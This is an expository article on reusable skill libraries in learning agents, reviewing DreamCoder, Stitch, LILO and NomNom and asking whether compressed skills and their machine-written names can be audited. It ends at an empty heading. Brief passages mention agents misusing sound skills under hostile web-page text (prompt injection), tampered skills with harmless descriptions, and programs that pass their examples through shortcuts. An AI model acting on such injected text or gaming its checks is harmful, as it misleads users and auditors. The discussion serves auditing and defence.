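# Reusable skill libraries in learning agents, and whether their compressed skills can be audited

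## What a skill library is, and what it means to audit a skill

A skill library is a collection of behaviours that a learning agent saves and reuses in later tasks, together with some way of choosing among them. Each skill can be a short program, a small neural network, written instructions or extra weights for a language model. Skill libraries appear in program synthesis (software that writes programs), evolutionary search, reinforcement learning (where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal) and, since 2023, agents built on large language models.

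A skill library is attractive because the agent doesn't have to work out the same thing twice. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new, because whatever it learned disappears when its context window (the text a model can take in at once) closes. A library keeps what the agent learned in compressed form, with a few lines or a block of numbers standing in for a long stretch of experience. How much an inspector can find out about those lines or numbers is a separate question from how well the agent performs with them.

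### Policies, options and skills

A household robot fetching a parcel from the porch follows a policy, a rule that picks its actions from what it observes. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions. For the robot, a state might consist of a camera image and the positions of its joints, and an action might be a set of forces to apply at those joints. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

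A single policy for every household task would be very hard to learn. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits it into a library of sub-policies and a mechanism that selects which one to use. Each sub-policy is a rule that picks actions for a stretch of time to complete part of a task, such as opening a door. The robot learns the door-opening sub-policy while fetching the parcel, stores it, and reuses it when it takes out the rubbish or lets the cat in.

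The standard formal version of a sub-policy is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include closed-loop policies that run over a period of time. "Closed-loop" means that the robot keeps looking at the door while it pulls, and does not replay a fixed sequence of movements. An option has three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

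- I gives the start states. It has the value 1 in states where the option may begin and 0 elsewhere. For the door, it would be 1 when the robot stands within reach of a closed door.
- π is the policy that picks the actions while the option runs, here the reaching, gripping, turning and pulling.
- β is the stopping rule. It gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there, close to 1 once the door stands open and close to 0 before that.

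A high-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, the chosen option runs until its stopping rule ends it, and then the high-level policy chooses again. A handful of these decisions can produce hundreds of motor commands.

Not every option makes real use of all three parts. Klissarov and colleagues point out that researchers often let options start in any state, or stop them after a fixed number of steps. This is convenient for training but unhelpful for inspection. For example, a start set that covers the whole house doesn't show which doors the robot can open.

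Work on language-model agents has adopted the same structure. Jiang and colleagues define a skill by an applicability condition, a policy, a termination condition and a callable interface (a name, parameters and return values). The first three correspond to the parts of an option. They add the interface because a language-model agent or another skill has to invoke the skill explicitly. *Skill-Pro* (2026) keeps the original three parts and writes them in plain language. Its applicability condition is a sentence describing a situation, which a model compares with what it currently observes.

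"Skill" is the broadest of these words and covers any stored, reusable behaviour that an agent can call on in later tasks, whatever its form. Some writers define it more narrowly. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) requires a skill to be a discrete package outside the model, which would seem to rule out behaviour absorbed into the model's weights. The broad sense is better for questions about auditing, because behaviour in weights is the hardest to inspect.

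A skill also differs from a tool, even when their code is the same. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of how skill libraries change over time, distinguishes the two by their history. A Python function is a tool if somebody gives it to the agent, but a skill if the agent proposed it, tested it before storing it, and revises it based on later attempts.

### The forms a stored skill can take

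Suppose the robot's door routine existed in four versions. As a program, it is a dozen lines that locate the handle, grip it, turn it and pull until the hinge passes a certain angle. If a library-learning system extracted those lines and made them callable, they are a learned function. As a neural sub-policy, the routine is a network whose numerical weights turn camera images into joint forces. As a skill file, it is a document, usually named SKILL.md and sometimes accompanied by scripts, that the language model controlling the robot reads before acting. As an adapter, it is a small set of extra weights that changes a frozen model's behaviour so that the model handles doors without reading anything.

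Li examined 124 papers published between 2023 and May 2026 and classified representative systems by the definition of "skill" each uses. Four of the classes form the core of the survey and differ sharply in what a person can do with them.

| Form of skill, after Li | Machine can run it | Editable without retraining | Portable to other models | Inspectable as text | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
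| Executable code | yes | yes | partly, given the same runtime | yes | tests and trial runs |
| Short lesson in natural language | no | yes | yes | yes | indirect, through later task success |
| Skill file | only with attached code | yes | yes | yes | code tests, a judging model or held-out tasks |
| Weights, including adapters | only through a compatible base model | no | no | no | behavioural probe |

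A behavioural probe means running the skill and watching what happens. It is the only check the survey lists for skills stored in weights. The survey marks one system that combines a prompt with trained weights as partially inspectable, presumably because a person can read the prompt but not the weights.

Li defines "inspectable" as auditable in textual form, so a "yes" in this table means only that there is a text to look at. Readers may not understand the text, and it may not determine what the agent does. A thousand lines of machine-written code with arbitrary variable names would get the same "yes" as the robot's twelve lines.

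Neural sub-policies are missing from the table because the survey excludes classical work on options. Jiang and colleagues do include learned policies in their own list of forms. They call them "opaque (hard to inspect/audit)", but grant that they capture subtle patterns of behaviour that are hard to write down. Klissarov and colleagues also allow for agents that consist of a single network, with options only implicit in the weights. An inspector would have to find a skill such as "open a door" within that network before examining it.

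### Description length and three kinds of compression

A skill is a compressed record of an agent's experience. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent's raw logs, memories of single episodes, skills and general rules on one scale, with more contextual detail lost at each step. It gives a very rough estimate that a skill takes up between a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of the space of the logs behind it. As the library grows, people may also change skills to make them smaller or use fewer resources, and these later changes matter at least as much to an auditor.

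The size of a library is often measured by description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write down the library plus everything expressed with it. Counting both prevents a system from making its programs look short by moving their steps into the library. Suppose the robot has three chores, each with 20 steps of its own and the same 12 steps for opening a door. Written out in full, the chores take 96 symbols, one per step. If the library stores the door routine once, with one extra symbol for its name, and each chore refers to it by that name, the library takes 13 symbols and each chore takes 21, for a total of 76. Sharing a short fragment can increase the total. A two-step fragment that occurs twice takes four symbols written out, but five if it is stored in the library, because the definition takes three and the two references take one each. Program-synthesis systems such as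 DreamCoder and Stitch turn this kind of count into an exact objective.

Moving the door routine into the library is an example of *factoring*, compression that replaces repeated structure with one shared, callable part. Factoring need not lose anything, since replacing the name with the 12 steps restores the original chore. Each chore is now shorter, but the reader has to look in the library to see the routine's steps, and if a machine chose the routine's name, it may be as uninformative as "f17".

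*Shortening* cuts the text of a skill while trying to keep its effect. Suppose the robot's two-page skill file includes one sentence warning that the cellar door sticks in wet weather. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of memory in deployed agents, developers asked a language model for a small set of highly relevant rules, and the model dropped lessons about particular situations because each had come up only once. The cellar door warning would be dropped for the same reason, and the shorter file might well read better than the old one. A reader who has only the new version couldn't tell that the warning was missing.

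*Internalisation* moves a skill from text or code into a model's weights, usually to make the skill more efficient to use. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, explains that written experience takes up context window space and computation at every use, and that putting it into the model's parameters is meant to avoid both. Some systems collect readable lessons and periodically train them into the weights. Another argument for internalisation is robustness. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent with a written skill has the ability only while it can retrieve and follow the external text, whereas learning in the weights changes the agent itself.

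Moving a skill from a file into a model's weights makes it harder to read. Zhang and colleagues describe rules in weights as opaque to inspection and impossible to update without retraining, whereas people could read and edit rules kept outside the model. Keeping the old skill file beside the new weights only partly solves this. The file documents what the training aimed at, but an inspector would also want to know whether the weights do the same thing.

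### Four questions for an audit

An audit is an inspection meant to establish what a skill does, including in situations where nobody has tested it. This untested behavior is what distinguishes an audit from an admission check, the test a proposed skill must pass before it enters the library. Admission checks are useful, but Li warns that passing one does not prove that a skill transfers broadly. For example, a door-opening routine that works on every door in a kitchen may still fail on doors elsewhere. Four questions cover what an admission check leaves unknown.

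Whether a person can read a skill depends largely on its form, and the survey's table is a first guide. Readability can also change over time, as when a readable skill file is later trained into an adapter.

*Can a reader predict what the skill does on a new input?* Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because it lacks the unusual push and jiggle the door needs. A more flexible low-level policy might have coped. Someone reading the robot's twelve-line program could predict the failure, because the program contains no branch for a handle that turns while the door stays shut. Jiang and colleagues also stress that code produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so ordinary software testing applies. Plain-language instructions are easy to read but harder to predict from, since the model has to interpret them. Two models may carry out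 "Pull firmly" differently, and so may one model on two different doors. Conversely, a person who has watched a neural sub-policy open hundreds of doors may predict the next attempt fairly well without being able to read any of its weights.

*Does the skill's name or description match its real effect?* Agents with large libraries cannot load every skill in full, so they choose from names and short descriptions and load the rest of a skill only after choosing it. Jiang and colleagues note that if the description is wrong, the agent may pick the wrong skill or overlook the right one. A tampered skill can also have a harmless description while its contents do damage. The prose in a skill file can conflict with the attached code, leaving the agent to decide which to follow. Options learned by a neural network often have no name, only an index number or a vector, so any label is somebody's later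 guess at what the behaviour is for. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow a robot's decisions more easily as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces at its joints, but this advantage of hierarchy depends on the labels being accurate.

A finding about one skill may not hold when the agent combines skills. Skills can call other skills. In an example from Jiang and colleagues' survey, a skill for deploying a web application calls one that sets up a database, which in turn calls one that changes the database's structure. For the robot, suppose that "open a door" ends when the door is open, and that "carry a parcel to the kitchen" begins with the parcel in hand and ends at the kitchen table. Each skill works as described, so an inspector who examined them separately would find nothing to report, but running one after the other leaves the front door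 open. The agent's surroundings can cause similar trouble. The same survey describes how hostile text on a web page can lead an agent to misuse a sound skill that has access to something valuable.

### Why reuse raises the stakes

Klissarov and colleagues compare a library of sub-policies to a software library, whose users can concentrate on what the whole program should do and ignore how each function works inside. Ignoring the internals also lets faults spread. If thirty chores call an "open a door" routine that pulls too hard on glass doors, all thirty have the fault, even those written without glass doors in mind. Jiang and colleagues point out that when several agents share a repository, a compromised skill reaches every agent that uses it. Repairs carry the same risk. Li observes that a bad rewrite can break many later calls, and so recommends that libraries record which version replaced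 which and keep a way to restore earlier versions.

Sharing a routine also saves the inspector work. Thirty separately written door routines would need thirty inspections, because each might hide its own small difference. One shared routine needs a single careful inspection, and a correction to it applies to every chore that uses it. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a skill verified in several contexts is more reliable than a plan made up on the spot, just as a tested library function is more reliable than code written in place. How much work this saves depends on whether the routine behaves the same when combined with other skills. If the robot grips the handle differently with a parcel under its arm, the inspector also has to look at the chores that call the door routine.

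## DreamCoder and Stitch: building a library by compressing programs

Library-learning systems write programs for a set of tasks and factor out the code those programs share. Much current work on them builds on *DreamCoder*, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) presented as a way of growing "interpretable" knowledge. Learned functions ought to be the easiest skills to audit, since a person can read, run and expand them. This makes DreamCoder a good first test of how readable skills remain after compression.

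### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder starts with a set of tasks and a small base language. In list processing, each task is a set of 15 input-output pairs, such as unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and the base language contains simple routines such as "take the first element". DreamCoder then repeats a cycle of three phases, which Ellis and colleagues name after waking and two kinds of sleep.

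In the waking phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network (the "recognition model") estimates from a task's examples which functions a solution is likely to contain. The system uses this estimate to try candidate programs from most to least probable, and keeps up to five that work for each task.

The first sleep phase, abstraction, enlarges the library by factoring out structure shared by the programs found while awake. This structure isn't always visible in the original programs. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number. Each handles the first element and then calls itself on the rest, but its own arithmetic is embedded in that recursion, so the two programs have little useful code in common as written. If the system first rewrites both to separate the arithmetic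 from the recursion, they share *map*, a function that applies another function to each element of a list.

To find such rewritings, DreamCoder searches every program that turns back into the original within three steps of substituting arguments into function bodies. This example has about 10¹⁴ such programs. Listing them would take centuries, so DreamCoder stores them in a data structure of about a million nodes, in which similar programs share their common parts.

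The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the recognition model, which is a neural network. A typical run has only 100 to 200 tasks, too few to train the network, so DreamCoder creates more by assembling random programs from its library and using what each program does as a new task. Half of the training examples come from these invented tasks and half from tasks solved while awake. As the library grows, new functions make solutions shorter but add options to every step of the search. The network offsets this by steering the search away from unlikely options.

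### The objective, and a worked example

Behind the cycle is a single score for a library L together with a program ρₓ for each task x:

log P(L) + Σₓ [ log P(x | ρₓ) + log P(ρₓ | L) ]

P(x | ρₓ) measures how well the program accounts for the task. For a task with fixed inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. P(ρₓ | L) is the probability of producing the program by drawing functions from the library, and it tends to fall with every extra call. P(L) penalises larger libraries. In the conference version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), it shrinks exponentially with the combined size of the library's functions. The negative logarithm of a probability can be treated as a length, so maximising the score means finding programs that solve the tasks while minimising the combined description length of the library and programs.

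DreamCoder can't optimise everything at once. It holds the library fixed while it searches for programs, then holds the programs fixed while it changes the library. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, a system that adds a language model to this loop, write a single library update in a simpler form. Choose the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |rewrite(ρ, f)|

where |f| is the length of the function, and the sum runs over all programs ρ after calls to f have replaced the fragments it can express.

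One of the functions in LILO's text-editing library is the expression for "any vowel":

`(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`

The fragment has nine symbols: four *or*s and five letters. Writing it out n times takes 9n symbols. Storing it once in the library and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 9 + n. (The count for the door routine in the previous section was one symbol higher because it included the name in the definition.) With two uses, the total falls from 18 to 11, and with five, it falls from 45 to 14. With one use, it rises from 9 to 10, so a fragment that occurs only once isn't worth storing.

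The vowel function takes no arguments. A function with arguments can be used in more programs, but every call must include them. Suppose some programs use 'y' in place of 'a', so the first letter has to be an argument. The body still has nine symbols, one of them now a placeholder, and each call needs two symbols, the function's name and the letter. If all five letters could vary, each call would need six.

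| Uses | Written out each time | Stored, no arguments | Stored, one argument | Stored, five arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| 5 | 45 | 14 | 19 | 39 |

With two uses, the five-argument version takes more symbols than having no library. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022) derive the general rule in *babble*. If the body has s symbols, including k arguments that each appear once, every use saves s − 1 − k symbols, and n uses save n(s − 1 − k) − s in total. The saving is larger when an argument appears several times in the body. In their function for drawing a regular polygon, the number of sides appears three times in the body but only once in each call.

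The rule favours specific functions over general ones. If every polygon in the training programs were a hexagon, a function fixed at six sides would compress those programs better than one that takes the number of sides as an argument, but it would be useless for a later task about octagons. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021), which extends DreamCoder by adding written task descriptions to its training, warns that functions learned from training programs may be overfit to the training tasks.

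### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing. They split 218 list-processing problems evenly between training and testing, and the system built a library of about 20 new routines. One of them was *filter*, which keeps only the elements of a list that meet a condition.

In text editing, a task might show "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T." and require a program that does the same for other names. DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and was then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after. The average search time fell from 235 to 40 seconds. The competition's best entry had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same time and processors. These figures measure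 the library and the trained network together, not the contribution of the stored functions alone.

Each of the 160 drawing tasks required a program that reproduced a picture by steering a simulated pen. After 20 cycles, the library contained routines for polygons, circles and spirals, with parameters for the features that vary within each family. It also contained a routine for radial symmetry, which takes another drawing program as input and repeats the result around a centre.

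In another 107 tasks, DreamCoder had to build towers of blocks with a simulated hand. Its library came to include routines for arches, staircases and bridges, which Ellis and colleagues liken to options with parameters because one call triggers a sequence of hand movements. In both drawing and tower building, DreamCoder solved nearly all the held-out tasks, while versions missing one of its two sleep phases never solved more than 60%.

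### Functions that call functions

DreamCoder's later functions call its earlier ones. In list processing, it first learned *filter*, then used it in a function that finds the largest element of a list, and used that in a function that finds the nth largest. Its program for sorting a list calls this last function for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the base language alone, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. Across the domains tested, DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library was deeper (a correlation of 0.79).

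The five-call version is easier to read only if the reader already knows the functions it calls. Someone who knows that one of them returns the nth largest element can understand the sorting program at a glance. But an inspector who wants to know what happens when a number occurs twice in the list has to open that function, and then the functions it calls, because "the nth largest" could count the repeated number once or twice. The fully unfolded version contains everything needed to settle the question, but the DreamCoder paper describes it as "long and cryptic".

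Code unfolded from the top can also grow quickly. Suppose a library has four functions stacked so that each calls the one below it three times, and the lowest makes three calls to the base language. The library contains only 12 calls, but one use of the top function unfolds into 81 calls to the base language. An inspector who works up from the bottom needs to read only the 12, provided they describe each function accurately before moving on to the next. A mistake about the lowest function would affect their understanding of every function above it.

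### Stitch: searching for the best function directly

DreamCoder's rewriting step limits it to small collections of short programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stitch, a faster alternative. Stitch builds candidate functions directly, starting from an empty outline and filling in one part at a time, without generating rewritten versions of the programs.

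In one of their examples, three arithmetic programs contain these fragments:

- `(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))`
- `(+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))`
- `(+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))`

The operator comes first, so the first line means 3 + (2 + 4) × 2. Stitch begins with a single hole, written `??`, which matches any piece of code. It fills in the hole step by step, and might reach `(+ 3 ??)` and eventually `(+ 3 (* α β))`, where α and β are arguments. This function matches all three fragments and is the best one for the example.

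There are far too many possible outlines to complete them all, so Stitch uses branch and bound, a standard method for discarding groups of candidates without examining each one. For every unfinished outline, it calculates an upper limit on how many symbols any completed version could save. The outline `(+ 3 ??)` matches the three fragments above, with seven symbols each, and also the three-symbol `(+ 3 x)` inside the second, so its limit is 24 symbols. If these programs were part of a larger collection where the outline matched nothing else, and Stitch had already found a function that saved 30 symbols, it could discard `(+ 3 ??)` and every completion of it.

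This is safe because filling in a hole makes an outline more specific, so it may lose matches but can't gain new ones, and because no function can save more at a given place than the full length of the code there. The limit is usually far too high, since it ignores the length of the calls that replace the code, but this only makes Stitch do extra work and never causes it to miss the best function.

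A second rule in Stitch's search discards a function if one of its arguments takes the same value everywhere, because a version with that value built in is normally shorter, as in the hexagon case. There is a small exception when the argument appears more times in the function's body than the programs use the function. Stitch may then settle for a slightly worse result, although Bowers and colleagues never saw this change the choice in their preliminary experiments.

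The guarantee applies to one function at a time. Stitch builds a library by finding a function, rewriting all the programs with it and searching again, and choosing the best function at each step may not produce the best library overall. "Best" also means only "most compressive", so the search may discard a function that a person would find clearer.

Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder on programs saved from DreamCoder's runs in five domains. Stitch typically took tens of milliseconds to find a function. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory, even though DreamCoder had eight processors and Stitch ran on a single thread. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's in four domains. In the fifth, list processing, they were usually better but sometimes worse, because Stitch couldn't learn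 functions such as *map* that take other functions as inputs. A slower prototype that combined Stitch with one step of DreamCoder's rewriting recovered five such functions in about 50 minutes, while DreamCoder needed more than two and a half days to find them.

Bowers and colleagues also ran Stitch on eight larger collections of 250 drawing or building programs each. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with hours of running time and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of the programs in each collection, taking between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds on average. They then measured how well those functions compressed the remaining 20%. For drawings of nuts and bolts, the training programs shrank by a factor of 12.0 and the unseen ones by 11.6. The largest relative gap was for bridges, at 4.4 against 3.8. This is good evidence against severe overfitting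 within a domain, though the unseen programs came from the same collections as the training ones.

### Different spellings and ordinary code

Stitch and similar systems compare the text of programs, so they can miss that two fragments do the same thing if they are written differently. For example, 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to a number, but a purely textual comparison can miss this shared pattern. Cao and colleagues show how such differences affect compression, using three drawing programs with a combined size of 208 nodes (roughly, symbols). Some of the programs enlarged a shape by a factor of one, which has no effect. Textual library learning could reduce these programs to 72 nodes, because the useless steps made every shape fit the pattern "scaled polygon". Removing those steps shortened the original programs to 196 nodes, but they then compressed only to 81.

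Their system, babble, also takes a list of equations for the domain, such as "any shape equals itself scaled by one". It represents all the equivalent versions of the programs together and looks for patterns they share. When given the tidier programs, it still reached 72 nodes. Missed equivalences give an inspector more code to check, because the library may contain two routines with the same effect and no indication that they are equivalent.

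DreamCoder and Stitch work on small functional languages, in which almost any fragment can become a function. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) applied Stitch to a subset of Python, where programs work by changing variables and many fragments make no sense on their own. The corpus was 122 test programs from a compiler course, each about seven lines long. Leroy rejected 3,123 incomplete fragments, 32 with impossible arguments (such as the operator `==`) and about 42,000 that were too small to be useful, which left six functions. It had to add arguments and return values to these functions so that they changed the right variables. The rewritten programs were about 4% smaller, but adding the library made the corpus 1.2% larger than the original. Bellur and colleagues regard this corpus as a worst case and expect larger codebases with more repetition to compress better.

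### Is the library interpretable?

The main evidence that DreamCoder's library is interpretable is that Ellis and colleagues looked through the routines it learned in the drawing experiment and recognised polygons, circles and spirals. They illustrate selected routines by running each with different parameters and printing the pictures. This is fairly convincing for drawing routines, because readers can see what they do. But Ellis and colleagues had designed the system and knew which shapes were in the training set. The main article doesn't report how many routines they couldn't interpret, or test whether anyone else could predict what a routine would do on a new input. It measures solved tasks, search times, and the size and depth of libraries.

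The conference version drops "interpretable" from its title, but Ellis and colleagues still describe programs in the learned language as more interpretable than their base-language equivalents. Two years later, Grand and colleagues, including Joshua Tenenbaum, who also worked on DreamCoder, wrote that its libraries are "not necessarily interpretable". They explain that reading one requires knowledge of the domain and of lambda calculus, the compact formal notation DreamCoder uses for its functions. The vowel expression first entered their own library as "fn_42".

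The objective rewards only correct answers on the given examples, short programs and short library functions. A program that uses a shortcut to get all 15 examples of a list task right scores as well on correctness as one that works on every list, and it scores better overall if it is shorter. The objective has no term for names or for whether a function corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise.

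Compression can still produce recognisable functions when the programs contain recognisable repetition, and some of DreamCoder's and Stitch's test material contained a lot of it. The training pictures came in families such as polygons and spirals. Cao and colleagues suspect that somebody generated the nuts-and-bolts programs automatically from human-designed building blocks such as "scaled polygon". If so, a system that finds a scaled polygon is recovering what a person put in. In the less regular Python programs, Bellur and colleagues found functions such as one that assigns two values to two variables and prints their sum. The corpora also differ in size and language, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to expect that compressing arbitrary code will produce concepts people already have.

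Even an obscure learned function can be expanded exactly, and an inspector can run it on any input they are worried about. DreamCoder also learns a recognition model, a neural network whose weights can't be expanded this way. That matters less for auditing a finished program, because the network only influences which programs the search tries first. The finished program is still code, and DreamCoder runs it on the task's examples before accepting it.

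## Can people and language models understand the learned functions?

A learned function with a label like "fn_42" is awkward for both people and language models to use when writing programs. Grand and colleagues ran into this problem while building LILO. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, a library of functions that Stitch had extracted from earlier solutions. Codex solved fewer tasks with the library than without it, even though the library let it use a whole block of code by writing one short label.

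### LILO's documentation step

LILO's tests covered string editing, scene reasoning and drawing. A string-editing task might be to replace the first letter of a word if it is a vowel. In scene reasoning, a program answers questions about objects, such as how many are red and made of rubber. In drawing, the program controls a simulated pen.

The unnamed functions did contain reusable structure. Grand and colleagues also gave them to a search program that tries combinations of functions without guidance from language. With only the base language, this search solved 22% of the string-editing tasks, 29% of the scene questions and 1% of the drawings. With the unnamed library, it solved 51%, 94% and 31%. The language model, however, couldn't determine when to use the functions. Grand and colleagues suspected that Stitch had in effect obfuscated the code by replacing familiar steps in the model's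 worked examples with meaningless labels.

Their remedy, AutoDoc, uses a second language model (gpt-3.5-turbo) to document the library one function at a time. For each function, the model receives the code, up to ten solved tasks that use it, and the names and descriptions of the functions it has already documented. It returns a name and a short description. The order matters because later names can build on earlier ones. After the model named the vowel expression "vowel_regex", the code for a consonant became "not vowel_regex", and the model named a later function that uses this code "replace_consonant_with_substring". The instructions allowed the model to leave a function unnamed if it couldn't come up with a good name, but it named every function.

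The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. In the rows marked "search", the system also looks for programs by systematic search, as DreamCoder does.

| Version | String editing | Scene reasoning | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named and described functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
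| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO: named functions and search | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The model's score in string editing fell by 23 percentage points when the functions were unnamed. The LILO paper's text gives 30.6, but that figure compares the best run of each version. The smaller drops in the other two domains are less certain because results with unnamed functions varied a lot between runs. Documentation recovered about ten points in string editing and two in scene reasoning, but made no difference in drawing. In all three domains, the model did no better with the documented library than with no library. Full LILO did best overall, but in string editing and scene reasoning it was less than half a point ahead of the version with search and no library.

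Grand and colleagues still needed Stitch to find the functions. When they asked GPT-4 to propose reusable functions, only 19% of its 5,250 attempts were valid code, and the valid ones hardly shortened the programs.

### Wrong descriptions

Grand and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in drawing to documentation errors. One function draws a polygon whose sides are twice the standard length, but its description says the length doubles with every step, which would produce an expanding spiral. Another polygon function has the name "turtle_loop_move_rotate", which lists the pen's movements without mentioning polygons. Documenting the functions in sequence can also spread errors, because the model may repeat a phrase that fitted one function when describing another.

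The libraries that Grand and colleagues print in full contain further errors in their function descriptions. In the string-editing programs, a period stands for "any letter", so a function that splits a word at '.' splits it into letters. Six of the ten descriptions refer instead to substrings separated by periods. In the scene library, the description of "filter_objects_by_material" mentions a "specified material", but the function has no input for a material and always selects metal objects.

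In a subtler case, "filter_by_color" and "filter_objects_by_color" are both described as returning the objects of a specified colour. The first starts with an empty list and adds the objects that match. The second starts with the full list and replaces each object that doesn't match with another object from the scene. If the scene contains something red, both functions return only red objects when given the colour red. If nothing is red, the first returns an empty list, while the second appears to return an object of some other colour. This difference would never show up in a task such as "find the gray rubber thing", which presupposes that there is one.

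### NomNom: checking a name by rebuilding the function

AutoDoc doesn't test whether a description is right. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) added such a test to NomNom, which names the functions in DreamCoder's list-processing programs. The researchers started with programs for 155 tasks. They removed three that passed their examples without doing what the task intended and eight that they couldn't explain themselves, which left 144 programs containing 344 functions. Their accuracy figures therefore apply only to functions that specialists could understand.

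One of the programs is DreamCoder's sorting program, with its two helper functions. (Ellis and colleagues describe one helper as finding the nth largest element, but for the list [9, 2, 7, 1], calling it for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, 2, 7 and 9, so it must count from the smallest.) When GPT-3.5 saw only the code, translated into Python, it proposed these names:

- "largestSmallestIndices" for the sorting function
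- "findNearestNumber" for the nth-smallest helper
- "getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue" for the largest-element helper

When Nazari and colleagues replaced the two helpers with conventional Python, the model named all three functions accurately. The obstacle was therefore how DreamCoder had written the helpers, not the underlying ideas. For example, its largest-element helper selects the numbers for which the list of greater numbers has length zero, then takes the first of them.

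NomNom's first improvement is to show the model what each function does when the program runs. It runs the program on its examples and records the inputs and outputs of every function. In the sorting program, the largest-element helper receives [1], [2, 1], [2, 7, 1] and [9, 2, 7, 1], and returns 1, 2, 7 and 9. Some of DreamCoder's functions return another function instead of a value. For these, NomNom records the final result once the remaining arguments are supplied.

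Even with these records, the model called the nth-smallest helper "genNextGreaterValue" in one run. The second improvement is a check meant to catch such mistakes:

1. A language model receives only the proposed name and the types of the function's inputs and outputs, and writes a new function to match.
2. NomNom puts the new function into the program in place of the original.
3. It runs the program on the original examples and keeps the name if every output is still correct.

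The function rebuilt from "genNextGreaterValue" failed, and NomNom rejected the name. The one rebuilt from "findLargestElement" passed. The full system tries up to 20 times to find a name that passes, and names the lowest functions first so that their names can help it name the functions above them.

To measure accuracy, Nazari and colleagues wrote a reference name for each function and had a student from outside the team check the names. They ran each version five times and reported the median.

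| Version | Names that match the reference | Functions that get a name | Functions that get a matching name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 24% | 82% | 20% |
| With input-output records | 60% | 97% | 58% |
| With records and the rebuilding check | 82% | 42% | 34% |
| Full NomNom | 79% | 76% | 59% |

The records account for nearly all of the increase in correct names. Adding the check and the retries raises the share of functions with a matching name only from 58% to 59%, but it reduces the share with a wrong name from about 39% to 17%. This helps inspectors because a wrong name may lead them to skip the code, whereas a missing name prompts them to read it. The check also makes many mistakes. In one run without retries, it approved 141 names, of which 25 were wrong, and rejected 82 of the 198 names that matched the reference.

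These percentages depend on a rough measure of whether two names match. Nazari and colleagues counted a name as correct if its spelling was similar enough to the reference. By this measure, "countElementsMatchingValue" was wrong because the reference was "countOccurrencesOfK", although the two mean the same thing. A wrong name could also be counted as correct, since "getNthLargestElement" and "getNthSmallestElement" share enough letters to match.

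### What readers did with the names

Nazari and colleagues also tested the names on 36 engineering students who knew Python, in two studies of 18 students each. In the first, students read four DreamCoder programs, two with names from the code-only version and two with NomNom's. They explained what each function did, then described how the program would handle a particular input. The average comprehension score was 18% with the code-only names and 76% with NomNom's.

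This is a large difference, but the study compared very bad names with very good ones. The researchers judged eight of the code-only names for the 12 functions misleading and the other four nonsense, while they judged all of NomNom's names in the study appropriate. No group saw the programs with neutral labels such as "g1", so the study can't separate the benefit of a good name from the harm of a misleading one. NomNom's accuracy over the whole collection was 79%, so a reader who relied on it for a whole library would also meet some wrong names.

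Some students noticed that a misleading name didn't fit the code but trusted it anyway. Others ignored the name and tried to work out the function themselves, usually without success. Students who couldn't explain a low-level function often couldn't explain the functions that called it either. Even with good names, students needed effort to confirm what the code did, and when they couldn't, some guessed from the names how the functions were related. Such guesses may be good enough for following a program, but an audit has to find where the name and the code disagree.

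In the second study, students rated names produced by different versions of the system and could see the input-output records. On a scale from 0 to 1, NomNom's names scored 0.89 on average and the code-only names 0.11. Most students just checked whether a name agreed with the records. Their approval is therefore good evidence that the names described the recorded behaviour, but weaker evidence that they describe what the functions do on other inputs.

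### What the rebuilding check proves

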